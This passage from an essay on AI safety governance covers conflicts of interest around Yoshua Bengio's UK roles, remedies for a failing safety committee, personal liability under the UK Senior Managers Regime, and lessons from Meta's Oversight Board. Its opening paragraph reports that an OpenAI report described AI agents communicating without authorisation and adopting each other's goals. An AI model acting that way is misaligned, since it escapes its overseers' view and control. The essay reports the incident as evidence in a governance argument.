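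A better check is to compare the brief with an account by someone who had the opposite interest. OpenAI had a strong incentive to play the incident down. Yet according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), the company's own August report called it a "warning shot" and described agents that communicated without authorisation and adopted each other's goals. This supports the panel's account of what happened, though not necessarily its wider conclusions about training. The UN should still publish each member's relevant interests and recusals, since readers cannot make this comparison for every report.

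### Yoshua Bengio's roles in the United Kingdom

Questions about Bengio concern how several legitimate roles fit together. The writer Peter Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, described two overlaps.

In April 2025 the British government announced that it planned to give Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without inviting other bids. It cited Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, who chaired the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* and needed a team that reported to him to research and write it. Mila was able to hire that team. Officials assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed.

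The second overlap involves the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio joined the fund's advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, one of which Bengio leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero's grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months.

In answer to a Lords question from October 2026, the government said that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects get money. The grant goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. These are important safeguards, and the government had announced both the project and Bengio's connection to it. But the published answer did not say what interests the board's members had declared or when they had to step aside, although the question covered both. It is also unclear whether the board helped shape the first call for proposals, which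 came out on the day the government announced the board.

Kahl objects that each institution can properly approve its own decision without anyone checking how Bengio's roles interact. Kahl stressed that these are questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. None of the evidence suggests that Bengio did anything improper, and it has no bearing on his expertise in AI, which is the reason so many institutions want him.

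The government could settle much of this by publishing one page that lists Bengio's relevant roles, the decisions he stayed out of, and who checked this. Without it, readers must either trust officials or suspect a scientist who may have followed every rule.

### What should follow a poor result

The remedy depends on the cause:

| What the assessment found | What to do first |
|---|---|
| Members had the evidence but misread it | Train them, then test them again with new faults |
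| Nobody has a critical ability | Appoint a qualified member, with outside help until then |
| The evidence never reached them | Give them access; training will not help |
| They noticed the problem but managers overruled them | Give them the power to delay a release |
| They noticed the problem and kept quiet | Look for a conflict of interest or fear of retaliation, and consider removal |

These remedies take months, so everyone who relies on the body should rely on it less in the meantime. A board can ask a second assessor to review each release. If the committee and the second assessor each find 70% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find 91%. A regulator can stop accepting the body's reports in place of its own checks. People can also rely on the body less in one area only. Tarnbrook's customers, for example, could keep trusting the committee on visible errors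 while asking someone else to look for omissions.

Removing a member is appropriate when they hide findings, refuse to take tests or keep failing after proper help. But a company might use a poor score to get rid of a critic. The company should therefore set the threshold for removal before the test, and someone outside management should mark the answers.

### Personal liability

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime shows how personal consequences can work. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that leading bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve each senior manager of a bank, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. The regime covers several overseers, including the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees,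 but not ordinary outside directors.

A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it shows that:

1. the firm broke a rule;
2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business;
3. the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The third condition protects a manager who made a sensible decision that turned out badly. An executive at the bank TSB fell short of that standard. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many people out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure they were sound. An AI executive who accepts a weak safety report could make a similar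 mistake.

The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is limited. In 2020 about 95% of firms surveyed by the Prudential Regulation Authority reported a positive effect, but firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Enforcement was also slow in the TSB case, which took five years. A frontier developer could release more than a dozen models in that time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps their death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. With too little exposure, naming the person responsible achieves nothing. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on whether the outcome was good. This standard is close to the British test of reasonable steps.

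Slabe would instead punish the company, through a new criminal offence for preventable harm caused by AI agents. But shareholders would bear most of a fine, and the executive who ignored the warning might lose nothing. At frontier developers, personal liability makes most sense for the executive who approves a release and the chair of the safety committee, because they have the authority to prevent harm. Extending it to every part-time specialist would probably drive away the biologists and model evaluators whom committees find hardest to recruit.

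### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions about which posts to remove from its platforms. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Suzanne Nossel (2026) drew on her experience as a member to assess what independent oversight of frontier AI would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed within earshot of the Sirens. An AI company would similarly accept limits before a profitable release tempts it to ignore them.

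Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, because it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. Two of her fellow board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, cited this criticism and set out what an independent body for AI would need:

- funding that the company cannot take back;
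- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause;
- standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

Meta has to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but the board can only make recommendations about policy. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations fully or in part. That figure is hard to interpret, because "in part" could cover a small change of wording and a board can raise its adoption rate by recommending things the company already wants to do.

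Critics doubt that the board has achieved much. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the board has avoided the hardest questions and has not given meaningful measures of its impact. When Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without consulting it, a coalition of civil society groups urged the board's members to resign in protest, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

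Meta's Oversight Board could overrule the company on a single post but not on the policy behind thousands of them. An AI safety committee would have the same weakness if its decisions were binding on minor test conditions but only advisory on releases. The conditions proposed by Yoshino and Lemos also don't test whether members can do the job. An excellent panel of lawyers could have the knowledge of law, language and culture needed to decide whether to remove a post, but would lack the technical skills needed to judge a model.

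Tarnbrook could bind itself in advance without setting up a new institution. It could promise now that if its committee again finds fewer than half of the planted omissions by May, Tarnbrook will release no model until a second assessor has reviewed the full test results. It could write this promise into customers' contracts so that they can enforce it.
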